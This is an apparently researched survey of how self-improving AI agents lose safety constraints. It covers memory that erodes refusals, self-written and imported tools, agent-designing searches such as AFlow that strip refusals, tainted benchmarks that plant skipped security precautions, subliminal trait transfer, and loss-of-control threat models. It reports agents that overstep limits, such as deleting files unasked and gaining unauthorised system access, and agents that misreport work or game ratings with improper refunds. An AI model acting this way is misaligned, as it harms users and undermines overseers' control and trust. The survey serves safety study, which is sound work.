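*Weight Coding* (2026) describes a working system that leaves deployment decisions to people. Its agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, edits the weights of a recommender system, which chooses what to show users of a large online service. The agent has controlled access to the production code, the training platform and the stored models. It tries edits on one day's data, measures the larger effects again on other days and discards any edit whose effect reverses. It evaluated over 2,000 configurations this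 way. Engineers choose which successful candidates to test on live users and use the results to decide what to release. The agent deploys a change only after an engineer has approved it.

The agent can therefore explore widely without deciding what users get, as long as the deployment system itself demands the engineer's approval.

The engineers also need evidence that the agent doesn't control. The agent built the software that evaluates its own edits and checked that software against the company's production evaluator. An error in the agent's software could mislead everyone about which edits are promising, but tests on live users give the engineers a second source of evidence before release.

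Live tests of a recommender measure how well it recommends, and they don't need to check for lost refusals because a recommender doesn't refuse requests. Retraining can make a language model refuse fewer harmful requests, so the person approving it needs to compare its results on a separate set of these requests with the original model's. An engineer who looked only at the kelp score would approve the same weakened model that the agent would have released on its own.

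## Agents that write their own memories and tools

An agent can also come to refuse less when nobody has changed its model or its code. Many agents save lessons from finished jobs, and some save small programs they have written, so that later runs can use them. When a new task x arrives, the software searches the memory for entries that resemble it and adds them to the model's context. The response is then

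y = M([x; mem(x)])

where M is the model and mem(x) is the set of entries retrieved for x. If mem(x) changes, the same model can answer the same request differently.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's only protection against deleting files is a rule in its prompt to ask first. One user lets it clear an old build folder because a backup exists, and the agent saves the lesson "clear old build folders when the disk is full". The next user has no backup, but the agent retrieves the lesson and deletes the folder without asking, even though the rule is still in its prompt. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that this can happen without an attacker, because an agent may keep a strategy that worked but lose the conditions that made it appropriate.

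*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a simulated university registrar's office. A student asked the agent to confirm that a course waiver was now fully approved. The agent found an earlier approval in its memory and, without checking anything, declared the waiver approved and said it had updated the records. A check written in code would have stopped both this agent and the one in the previous example.

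### Three rounds of ordinary programming

The largest measured drop in refusals comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies for later tasks. (SEAgent, which practises using a computer, is a different system.) Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weights coding model, and had it work on real software issues from SWE-bench for three rounds. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen, once without the strategies and once with them in its context.

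This is the coding agent from the first section. After it learned the strategies by fixing ordinary bugs, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent and its attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

Deleting the strategies would restore the original refusals, because the weights haven't changed, but the agent would also lose any skill it had gained. The result covers only one model and one way of summarising experience, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

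### Learning what earns a good rating

An agent can also learn to please its raters at someone else's expense. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the agent offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. Seven leading models gave unsafe responses in 71.8 per cent of cases on average, but in none when they had no memory.

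Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test in a February risk report with 11 mostly newer models. The averages across those models were:

| Field (10 cases each) | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

In sales, the models gave unsafe responses in about half the cases even without memory, so memory explains only part of the final figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any field, with or without memory, so the effect isn't inevitable.

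Both studies come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the second is not an independent replication. The researchers also wrote the histories themselves, so the percentages show how models respond to a misleading history but give little indication of how often an agent would build one up in real use. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found substantial losses of safety when memories accumulated under biased feedback. Their benchmark, *MemEvoBench*, includes deliberate tampering as well.

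### A sudden collapse

To see how such a habit forms, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B. Every ten rounds, they gave it the same kind of ten-query safety test. Its safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

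The models that trained themselves in Absolute-Zero became less safe gradually, but a memory entry can have its full effect the first time the agent retrieves it. Developers have to test soon after the agent saves something new to catch a sudden change. If they test once a month, the agent could give improper refunds for weeks.

A bad memory is easier to find and delete than a bad change to the weights. But if the agent has already granted more refunds, it may have saved those as successes too, and deleting the first memory would leave the others in place.

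This was one simulation with ten test queries, and the explanation comes from reading the logs. Rerunning it without the improper refund would be a stronger test of that explanation.

### Learning only from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when every task an agent learns from is harmless. They used seven models and two memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks, and ReasoningBank adds lessons from successes and failures as the agent works.

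With the first system, web agents learned from 812 harmless website tasks, and household agents learned from 269 harmless chores in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks from three benchmarks. The attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On BrowserART, which has 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the models, it rose by 3 to 12 percentage points on the household tasks and by 2 to 7 points on the web tasks from Agent-SafetyBench.

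With ReasoningBank, the rate rose early and then stayed high. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, it rose slowly from about 52 to just over 55 per cent. Memory can therefore erode safety gradually, as well as through a sudden collapse like the one in the refund simulation.

Greater skill could account for some of these increases. Three annotators examined cases in which retrieved memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the memory had only helped the agent format its plan correctly. Such cases made up at most 17 per cent of the total on BrowserART but between 18 and 39 per cent on the household tasks, so part of the household increase reflects skill.

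In the remaining cases, the agent had followed a general procedure for completing tasks, or had reused an action, such as lighting something, that was harmless in its original setting but dangerous in the new one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents mostly learn how to proceed from memories of completed tasks, and rarely learn when to stop. Household agents that retrieved seven or nine memories were consistently less safe than those that retrieved one or three.

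The researchers also let agents gather experience from 50 harmful tasks. When the memories recorded only completed harmful tasks, the attack success rate kept rising. Including memories of refusals largely prevented the rise, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Agents can apply both remembered refusals and remembered procedures too widely.

### Is it the memory or the longer context?

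Retrieved memories make the prompt longer, and length alone can change how often a model refuses requests. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this without a memory system by padding requests with up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent or less, and GPT-5's stayed high.

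GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Prompt length clearly matters, but its effects on these models went in different directions. It is therefore a poor explanation for why all seven of Zhao and colleagues' models became less safe, especially since the additions to their prompts were far shorter.

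Zhao and colleagues tested length directly. They removed the memories and expanded the system instructions to make up the difference. On BrowserART, the attack success rates were:

| Model | No memories | ReasoningBank memories | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
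| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions had little effect, which suggests that the content of the memories, not their length, made the agents less safe. But GPT-4o lengthened the instructions by adding details, clarifications and constraints, which may have made the agents more careful and hidden some effect of length. On the household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B were safer with the longer instructions than they had been at the start. Adding unrelated text of the same length would have been a better test of the effect of length.

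Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform called SecLaw. In each of 20 tests, the agent had saved a note on how to do a routine job, and following the note uncritically would expose a password. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless memories from unrelated work. As this material grew, the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10 per cent (two of 20 tests) on OpenClaw and 30 per cent (six of 20) on SecLaw.

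The note was the same every time, so the surrounding memories must have caused the increase. Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. A large memory may dilute the model's attention to safety instructions. The unrelated memories also dealt with configurations and services, which may have made handling passwords seem routine. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the memory's length from that of its content.

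They also show how easily violations can be wrongly attributed to memory. An email agent accumulated violations as it worked through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An agent with no memory also accumulated violations, because the emails became more sensitive over time. For their main experiments, the researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved entry.

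In simulated medical and university offices, this rate reached 30 to 50 per cent for memory systems that search widely through old material. It stayed around 10 to 20 per cent for a system that keeps only recent messages. The researchers had picked requests likely to cause trouble, so these are not rates to expect in normal use. Shuffling past messages left most of the increase in place, which suggests that the accumulated content is the main cause.

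The SE-Agent experiment had no comparison prompt of equal length, so prompt length may account for some of the 45-point drop in refusals. Given what Zhao and colleagues found, the prompt's content is more likely to be the main cause. Length probably adds to the problem in agents that load large memory files in full.

### Tools that agents make for themselves

A saved program can bypass a model's caution in a way that a saved note can't, because the model may not detect a risky step inside a tool it calls by name, even if it would hesitate when writing that step out.

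Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but carried a security risk. Agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction says "over 76%", but its detailed results give 76 per cent as the highest figure.)

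On average, the tool was flawed in 34.5 per cent of cases. In another 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it on the second task without a check that task required. Even a perfect scan of each new tool would therefore miss almost half of the unsafe cases.

In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool that removes personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. The tool worked as intended on those records, but the agent later used it on medical records, where the ages and postcodes it left in could identify patients. Earlier safety evaluations judged a skill file on its own, whereas *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines whether a saved skill is unsafe on a later task.

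In the February report, Liu and colleagues found unsafe reuse in 24 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2 and up to 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 43 per cent across the 11 models. This lower average isn't clear evidence of progress, because it covers only cases in which the agent reused its stored tool and so isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The reported rate before self-evolution is zero by definition, because an agent with no stored tools can't reuse one. A comparison with agents that write new code for every task would show how much of the risk comes from saving tools.

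### Tools from the internet

Agents can also turn other people's code into tools. Shao and colleagues prepared 371 samples by adding malicious code to eight popular open-source projects, then asked agents to package each sample as a tool. Of the six models tested, Qwen3-235B refused the most, but that was only 27 samples (7.28 per cent). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B refused one each.

The 11 models in the February report accepted between 82 and 95 per cent of such projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 86 per cent, although it had resisted every misleading history in the memory test, so resistance to such histories evidently doesn't carry over to bad code.

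The models probably weren't looking for malicious code, since telling them to check first helps many of them considerably. These low refusal rates therefore don't show that they would knowingly install it. The result is still serious for an agent's constraints, because an imported tool can run with the agent's permissions but isn't bound by the instructions in the agent's prompt.

### Who approves a new skill

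The software around an agent also affects what it keeps. In June 2026, Lin and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source personal assistant. In Hermes, a background process reviews conversations and saves new skills as executable files without anyone's approval. OpenClaw holds a proposed skill until the user approves it.

The researchers tried to plant 40 harmful items in each system, running each attempt three times with GPT-5 as the model. All 40 persisted in Hermes. Its security scanner is off by default for skills the agent writes, because the design treats them as trusted. When the researchers sent the same items through the ordinary installation route, where the scanner runs, it stopped one of the 40, so turning it on for self-written skills would probably not have helped much.

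OpenClaw held all 40 skills for approval, so none took effect automatically. But the test didn't measure how many a real user would have approved, and some of the harmful skills looked like ordinary utilities. Approval of new skills also doesn't cover everything an OpenClaw agent writes: the agents in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests saved workflow notes directly to memory files and later followed them.

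OpenClaw agents can rewrite the file that holds their standing instructions, and in one experiment this made them slightly safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some of them edited this file on their own initiative. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell for all four, from 53 to 33 per cent for the weakest model and from 3 per cent to zero for the strongest.

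The likely reason is what the agents had been reading, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook were about security awareness. A forum with popular posts praising quick compliance might have had the opposite effect. Agents that started with strict security instructions mostly kept them, but the software allowed them to change those too.

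## Agents that design other agents

When an agent designs another one, a constraint can disappear just because the designer leaves it out. A reviewer then sees no deleted line indicating that something is missing.

### A designer that writes code

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, describe automated agent design, or ADAS, as a search with three parts. The search space determines which agents are possible, the search algorithm chooses which to try next, and the evaluation function scores each one. They searched among Python programs because a program can in theory express any combination of prompts, tools and control flow.

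In their system, Meta Agent Search, a designer agent writes new agents but never changes itself. The researchers supplied a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with basic functions such as sending a query to a language model. For each new agent, the designer only has to write one function that takes in a task and returns an answer. A round goes as follows:

1. The designer reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores. The archive can start with well-known designs by people, such as an agent that reasons step by step before answering.
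2. It describes an idea for a new agent, writes the code, and reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
3. The new agent attempts a set of validation tasks. If the code crashes, the designer can try to repair it up to five times.
4. The agent joins the archive along with its score.

In a test on visual logic puzzles, the designer agent ran on GPT-4 for 25 rounds, and the agents it wrote ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best agent had an elaborate routine for criticising its own draft answers, which combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, though the agents that introduced those ideas had not scored especially well. Agents designed for one set of mathematics problems also beat hand-designed agents on two other sets, by 25.9 and 13.2 per cent.

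Those models are long out of date, but later systems use much the same loop, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) summarises as "sample-evaluate-iterate". Some newer systems instead write a new group of agents for every query, so a group may finish its only job before anyone has tested it.

Hu and colleagues point out that the evaluation function could score safety as well as performance, cost or speed, though in their experiments it scored only performance. They also argue that agents written as code are safer because people can read them. But a missing check is harder to notice than something the code contains, especially if the reader has no list of the checks that should be there.

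### What a new agent starts with

Suppose the designer works under several limits of its own. Which of them also apply to an agent it writes depends on where they are kept:

| Where the designer's limit is kept | Does it apply to the new agent? |
|---|---|
| The model's trained refusals | Only if the new agent runs on the same model |
| The sandbox and its permissions | Only if the new agent runs inside the same sandbox |
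| A framework that all the agents use | Yes, unless the new agent's code can go around it |
| The designer's prompt | Only if the designer copies it |
| Checks in the designer's own scaffold | Only if the designer writes them again |
| A user's instruction in the designer's memory | Only if the designer passes it on |

In the logic-puzzle test, for example, the new agents had GPT-3.5's refusal behavior rather than GPT-4's. A designer that would decline a request can write an agent that accepts it, even if no one intended this. Shutting down the designer also doesn't stop the agents it created, unless someone has set up the shutdown to cover them too.

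The framework is a good place for a rule that every new agent should follow. If the framework's function for running commands requires confirmation before deleting a file, the designer doesn't have to remember the rule. But the new agents are ordinary Python programs, which can delete files without calling that function unless the sandbox stops them.

### Searching over workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2024) searches a narrower space. It designs workflows, in which code connects several calls to a language model. It varies the prompts and the connecting code but keeps the model, the randomness of its answers and the output format fixed. It can also use ready-made building blocks, such as one that has the model review and revise an answer and another, called Ensemble, that picks one answer from several.

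The aim is to find the workflow

W* = argmax G(W, T)

where T is the task and G is the function that scores a workflow W on it. Like the utility in Shao and colleagues' notation, G contains nothing about safety unless someone puts it there. A model proposes a change to an existing workflow, the system runs the new version several times on validation problems, and it records whether the change helped. When the search returns to a workflow, the model sees which earlier changes to it worked and which failed. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses a similar search to improve packages of agent skills.

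To choose which of n workflows to build on, AFlow gives workflow i the probability

Pᵢ = λ/n + (1 − λ) · e^(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ e^(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where sᵢ is its score, s_max is the best score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The first term gives every candidate some chance, including the blank workflow that the search began with. The second favours high scores. On six benchmarks, the resulting workflows did 5.7 per cent better on average than designs made by people.

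### Three answers and one choice

Shao and colleagues tested how this kind of search affects refusals. They started with a workflow that called the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct once, and had AFlow improve it for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They then tested the original workflow and the best new one on the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen.

| | Before | After 20 rounds |
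|---|---|---|
| HumanEval problems solved (validation set) | 81.6% | 93.3% |
| Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% |

With a new workflow, the model refused 9 requests instead of 58, although its weights had not changed. The workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and then had the model choose one.

One request was for a program that sends spam from hijacked computers under the control of a remote server. Two of the three answers only printed messages saying they had contacted the server. The third connected to it and waited for commands. In the final step, the model was prompted for the "most consistent" answer, which would normally mean the one that most attempts agree on. It instead chose the third answer as the most consistent with the request, because that answer was more detailed and followed every step of the description.

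Choosing the most complete answer is sensible for ordinary programming problems, because a more complete program is more likely to pass the tests, but for a malicious request it selects the most harmful answer available.

The same preference can remove refusals, since a refusal contains no code at all. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the three answers is a refusal with probability r = 0.363, independently of the others. The refusal rate of the whole workflow then depends on how the last step chooses:

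| Rule for the last step | Formula | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an answer that complies, if there is one | r³ | 4.8% |
| Follow the majority | 3r² − 2r³ | 30.0% |
| Refuse if any answer is a refusal | 1 − (1 − r)³ | 74.2% |

The first figure is close to the 5.6 per cent that Shao and colleagues measured, but the match may be partly coincidental. They ran the model with little randomness, so its three answers to each request were probably often similar, and AFlow may also have changed the prompts. But the calculation shows how much a workflow can change a model's refusals just by combining its answers differently.

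Shao and colleagues added an instruction to avoid unsafe answers to the prompt for the last step. The refusal rate rose only to 13.1 per cent, and the attack success rate fell to 77.5 per cent. They call this a patch, because someone first has to find the step causing the trouble, and another search may produce a different workflow.

This was one search with one model, which was already willing to write most of the malicious code. The model's starting refusal rate also varies with the set-up. In another of their experiments, it refused 46.3 per cent of the requests before it had learned anything. Some of the rise in attack success may just reflect better code. An engineer could also have built the same three-answer workflow by hand, since the technique is common, but might have considered how it would handle a harmful request, which AFlow was not set up to test.

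### Variation, selection and inheritance

One search can remove a safeguard by chance, and over many generations of agents the loss can become close to certain. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* explains this through variation, selection and inheritance. A designer produces agents that differ from one another, an evaluator decides which to keep, and later agents build on those. In the survey's example, two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score and reuses it in later jobs, and a model trained on those jobs may learn it too.

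A numerical example shows how quickly selection can work. Suppose every agent in the first generation has a safety check and scores 80 per cent, but would score 82 per cent without it. The designer bases each new agent on an earlier one. It fails to copy the check in 5 per cent of cases and never adds it back.

Suppose also that the designer picks parents by the second term of AFlow's rule, with scores in percentage points. An agent with the check then has a weight of e^(−0.4 × 2) = 0.45, compared with 1 for an agent without it. If x is the share of agents that have the check, the share in the next generation is on average

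x′ = 0.95 · 0.45x / (0.45x + 1 − x).

| Generation | With selection by score | If parents were picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 90% |
| 4 | 47% | 81% |
| 6 | 13% | 74% |
| 8 | 3% | 66% |

If forgetting were the only cause of loss, two-thirds of the agents would still have the check after eight generations. When agents without the check also score two points higher, it nearly disappears, even though no agent tried to remove it.

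The designers could deduct three points from any agent without the check. Such an agent would then score 79, and selection would favour keeping the check. But the designer would still omit it in 5 per cent of cases, and the share of agents with the check would settle at about 85 per cent. Rejecting every agent that lacks the check would work better, provided the test for it is reliable.

When many related agents share a fault, they may have inherited it or developed it separately, for instance because they all run on the same model. To find out which, someone has to trace where each agent's code, data and memories came from, and test the descendants individually.

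### Flaws learned from a test

In the last example, the check disappeared because the test didn't account for it. An agent can also learn something harmful from a test. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, a September 2026 study, takes its title from a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could secretly reinsert a flaw into every new version of itself. The study examines whether a tainted benchmark could do something similar to coding agents that write their own successors.

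The researchers wrote a few programming tasks in which a solution passed only if it left out a standard security precaution. Leaving it out can be justified in special cases, so the tasks didn't look malicious. A second set of tasks was almost identical, but solutions that included the precaution could pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine, *Hyperagents* and the Self-Improving Coding Agent then improved themselves on these tasks. Afterward, the researchers gave the evolved agents ten neutral tasks, three times each, in which the precaution caused no difficulty.

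In every run of *Hyperagents* and the Self-Improving Coding Agent on the tainted tasks, the evolved agent left out the precaution in all 30 solutions. After runs on the clean tasks, none of the solutions left it out. The systems had written themselves an instruction to skip the precaution, and the agents followed it even when this was unnecessary. Some of the instructions applied only to special cases, but the agents followed them in other cases too.

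In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, three reviewer models assess each proposed change, but they did not block the instruction. In one run, the model proposing changes labelled the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested restricting it. The reviewers recommended only simpler wording, and the instruction stayed because agents that followed it passed the tests.

The flaw was also hard to remove. When the researchers continued the evolution on clean tasks, the agents still wrote at least 28 flawed solutions out of 30. A general benchmark for secure programming barely helped, as the agents still wrote at least 27. Tasks that penalise this specific flaw can only be written by someone who knows what it is. They reduced the number to 8 in one system and to zero in the other two, but the harmful instruction disappeared completely only in *Hyperagents*.

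The attack often failed, though. Several other flaws the researchers tried didn't spread well. The Darwin Gödel Machine picked up the flaw only after they rewrote one of its internal prompts, and then only with one of three models. The original prompt steered the system toward general improvements, which seems to have protected it by accident. Every task in the tainted benchmarks was also tainted, and a few such tasks hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones might have had less effect.

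Even without an attacker, an agent that evolves in a simplified test environment could learn to drop a precaution in the same way, though the study didn't test this. Test environments often differ from real ones, and a precaution that makes sense in real use may cause failures in the test.

### Traits that pass through training data

Designer agents can also pass on traits by generating training data for a new model, and these traits may be invisible, unlike an instruction to skip a precaution, which anyone reading the agent's code can see. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), cited in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, showed that a model can acquire a trait from data that never mentions it. In one experiment, the researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer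 owls too. Teachers with harmful tendencies passed them on in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data.

The effect has an important condition. Cloud and colleagues saw it when the teacher and the student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Suppose both start with weights M, and the teacher's trait is a small change Δ to them. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

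ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The part of this change that points in the direction of Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject, even numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's trait or at least not away from it. If the two models start from different weights, J is different for each, and the argument no longer works.

The effect also requires training. An agent that only reads the numbers in its prompt doesn't pick up the trait, so workflows like AFlow's are not exposed to it. The risk is greatest when an agent generates data to train its own successor, because the two usually share a base model. Someone who checked that data for harmful content could find nothing wrong, though tests of the trained model could still reveal the trait if they covered it.

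### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

If agents train each other for many rounds without people, all of these effects could build up. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a society of agents can't continually improve itself, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once.

Their proof compares the agents with π*, an ideal distribution of outputs by human standards of safety. Let Θₜ be the state of all the agents after round t. In an isolated society, the next state depends only on the present one, and nobody supplies new information about π*. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

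I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about π*. The agents can't learn anything new about human standards by talking among themselves.

This is correct, but it shows only that the information can't increase, and it may stay the same. Information also doesn't determine behaviour, since a model may know exactly what people consider harmful and do it anyway. Training without outside help could even make a model act more consistently on what it already knows.

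To argue that safety declines, Wang and colleagues consider agents that train on a sample of N of their own outputs in each round. If a certain kind of safe output makes up a fraction p of everything they produce, the sample contains none of it with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If one output in 10,000 is a refusal of some rare request, a sample of 10,000 outputs will include no such refusal about 37 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues assume that when a sample contains neither this kind of output nor anything similar, training makes it less likely by at least a certain proportion, apart from a small error term. Under this assumption, rare safe behaviour would tend to disappear.

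That assumption is plausible, because training on harmless tasks often weakens refusals. But the paper doesn't derive it, and the conclusion depends on it. The abstract also calls a safe isolated system "impossible", while the formal result says only that isolated systems "typically" become less safe.

They also measured two small systems over 20 rounds, with all agents running on the model Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers tested each round's agents on 50 harmful requests, with added text designed to get past refusals, and on 817 questions that check for common misconceptions.

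In both systems, the attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on, and the agents' answers became less truthful. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The system with memory lost its resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

These results agree with what Shao and colleagues found for self-training and memory. But they don't test the theorem, which describes agents that learn to imitate a sample of their own outputs, because neither system worked that way. The experiment also had no comparison group with outside feedback, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. The agents were easy to attack from the start, and 20 rounds with one small model can't establish what must happen in every society of agents.

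The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, the social network for agents. Wang and colleagues describe agents that elaborated a fictional religion called "Crustafarianism", and others that applauded a call to break free of human control. These are anecdotes, and Wang and colleagues don't count how often agents objected. Moltbook also isn't isolated, since one of the cases began with a user who urged AIs to go on strike. When Liu and colleagues tested instructions that an agent had rewritten during its time on Moltbook, the models that used them became slightly safer.

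Wang and colleagues tie all this together with an analogy to the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated physical system never decreases. They describe safety as a state of low entropy that decays without outside effort. But their proof doesn't use the second law, and a model's entropy is a poor measure of its safety. A model that always gives the same refusal has zero entropy, and so does one that always gives the same harmful answer. The paper also applies the analogy inconsistently. It describes agents that invent a language people can't read as approaching "minimum entropy", although low entropy is supposed to be safe. One of its proposed remedies preserves entropy by keeping the agents diverse, while another releases it by making them forget.

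Two of the remedies also weaken the claim of impossibility. One is a filter with fixed safety rules, and the other regularly compares the agents with the original model and resets them if they have drifted too far. Both could be in place before the society is closed off. They would supply no new information about human standards afterwards, so the society would still be isolated by the paper's definition. It could keep improving while the filter or the stored original limited how far its safety declined, as long as the agents couldn't change either of them. However, fixed rules would cover less and less of what the agents do as they encounter situations that the people who wrote the rules never considered.

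## From lost constraints to catastrophe

The agents in these experiments lost refusals and checks, but people could still read their logs, restore an earlier version or switch them off. A catastrophe would require those remedies to fail as well. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the harm. Self-modifying agents could bring this about in five steps:

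1. Companies hand agents much of the work of building AI, including some of the training and testing.
2. Some of the agents' constraints weaken, and nobody notices.
3. The weakened agents help to build their successors and the models that check them.
4. Later generations become more capable.
5. When people do notice the problem, they can't correct it.

If each of the five steps had a 55 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.55⁵). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the calculation only illustrates how moderate doubts about each step combine. It also leaves out other routes to disaster. For example, an agent with enough access could do great harm without building a successor.

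### How much of AI development agents already do

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

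The account appeared about a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some observers suspected the company of stirring up interest. That is a reason to look for other evidence, although the other detailed figures come from a company with a similar stake.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. But people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. They had also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The OpenAI employee who described the training of experimental models as largely automated also said people directed the experiments.

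The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of its authority. Anthropic released a more useful figure in September, according to Scribner. It said that AI was leading about 26 per cent of the company's research and development work and collaborating on 90 per cent.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that suggests why people are still in charge. Two models each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better training method. Their results were compared with those of a method that researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Two newer models also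 fell short of the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data.

This test covered only one invention. Agents do much better when the goal is fixed and progress is easy to score. In an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. Agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

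The first step is partly complete. Agents do much of the work of building AI but make few of the important decisions, and nobody knows how quickly that will change. But having access matters more to the erosion of constraints than inventing new methods, as with the imaginary maintenance agent that trained away its own refusals.

### Weakening that nobody notices

Researchers have measured safety constraints weakening many times, but mostly in small or experimental systems. The claim that the same would happen at a leading company is an inference. Such companies test their models before release and can add safety training after any step that weakens the constraints. No study has followed one constraint through several generations of a leading model while agents do more and more of the development.

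There is better evidence that people can be slow to notice a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because the first search had overlooked a set of transcripts. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts later found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the wider search's first stage had flagged.

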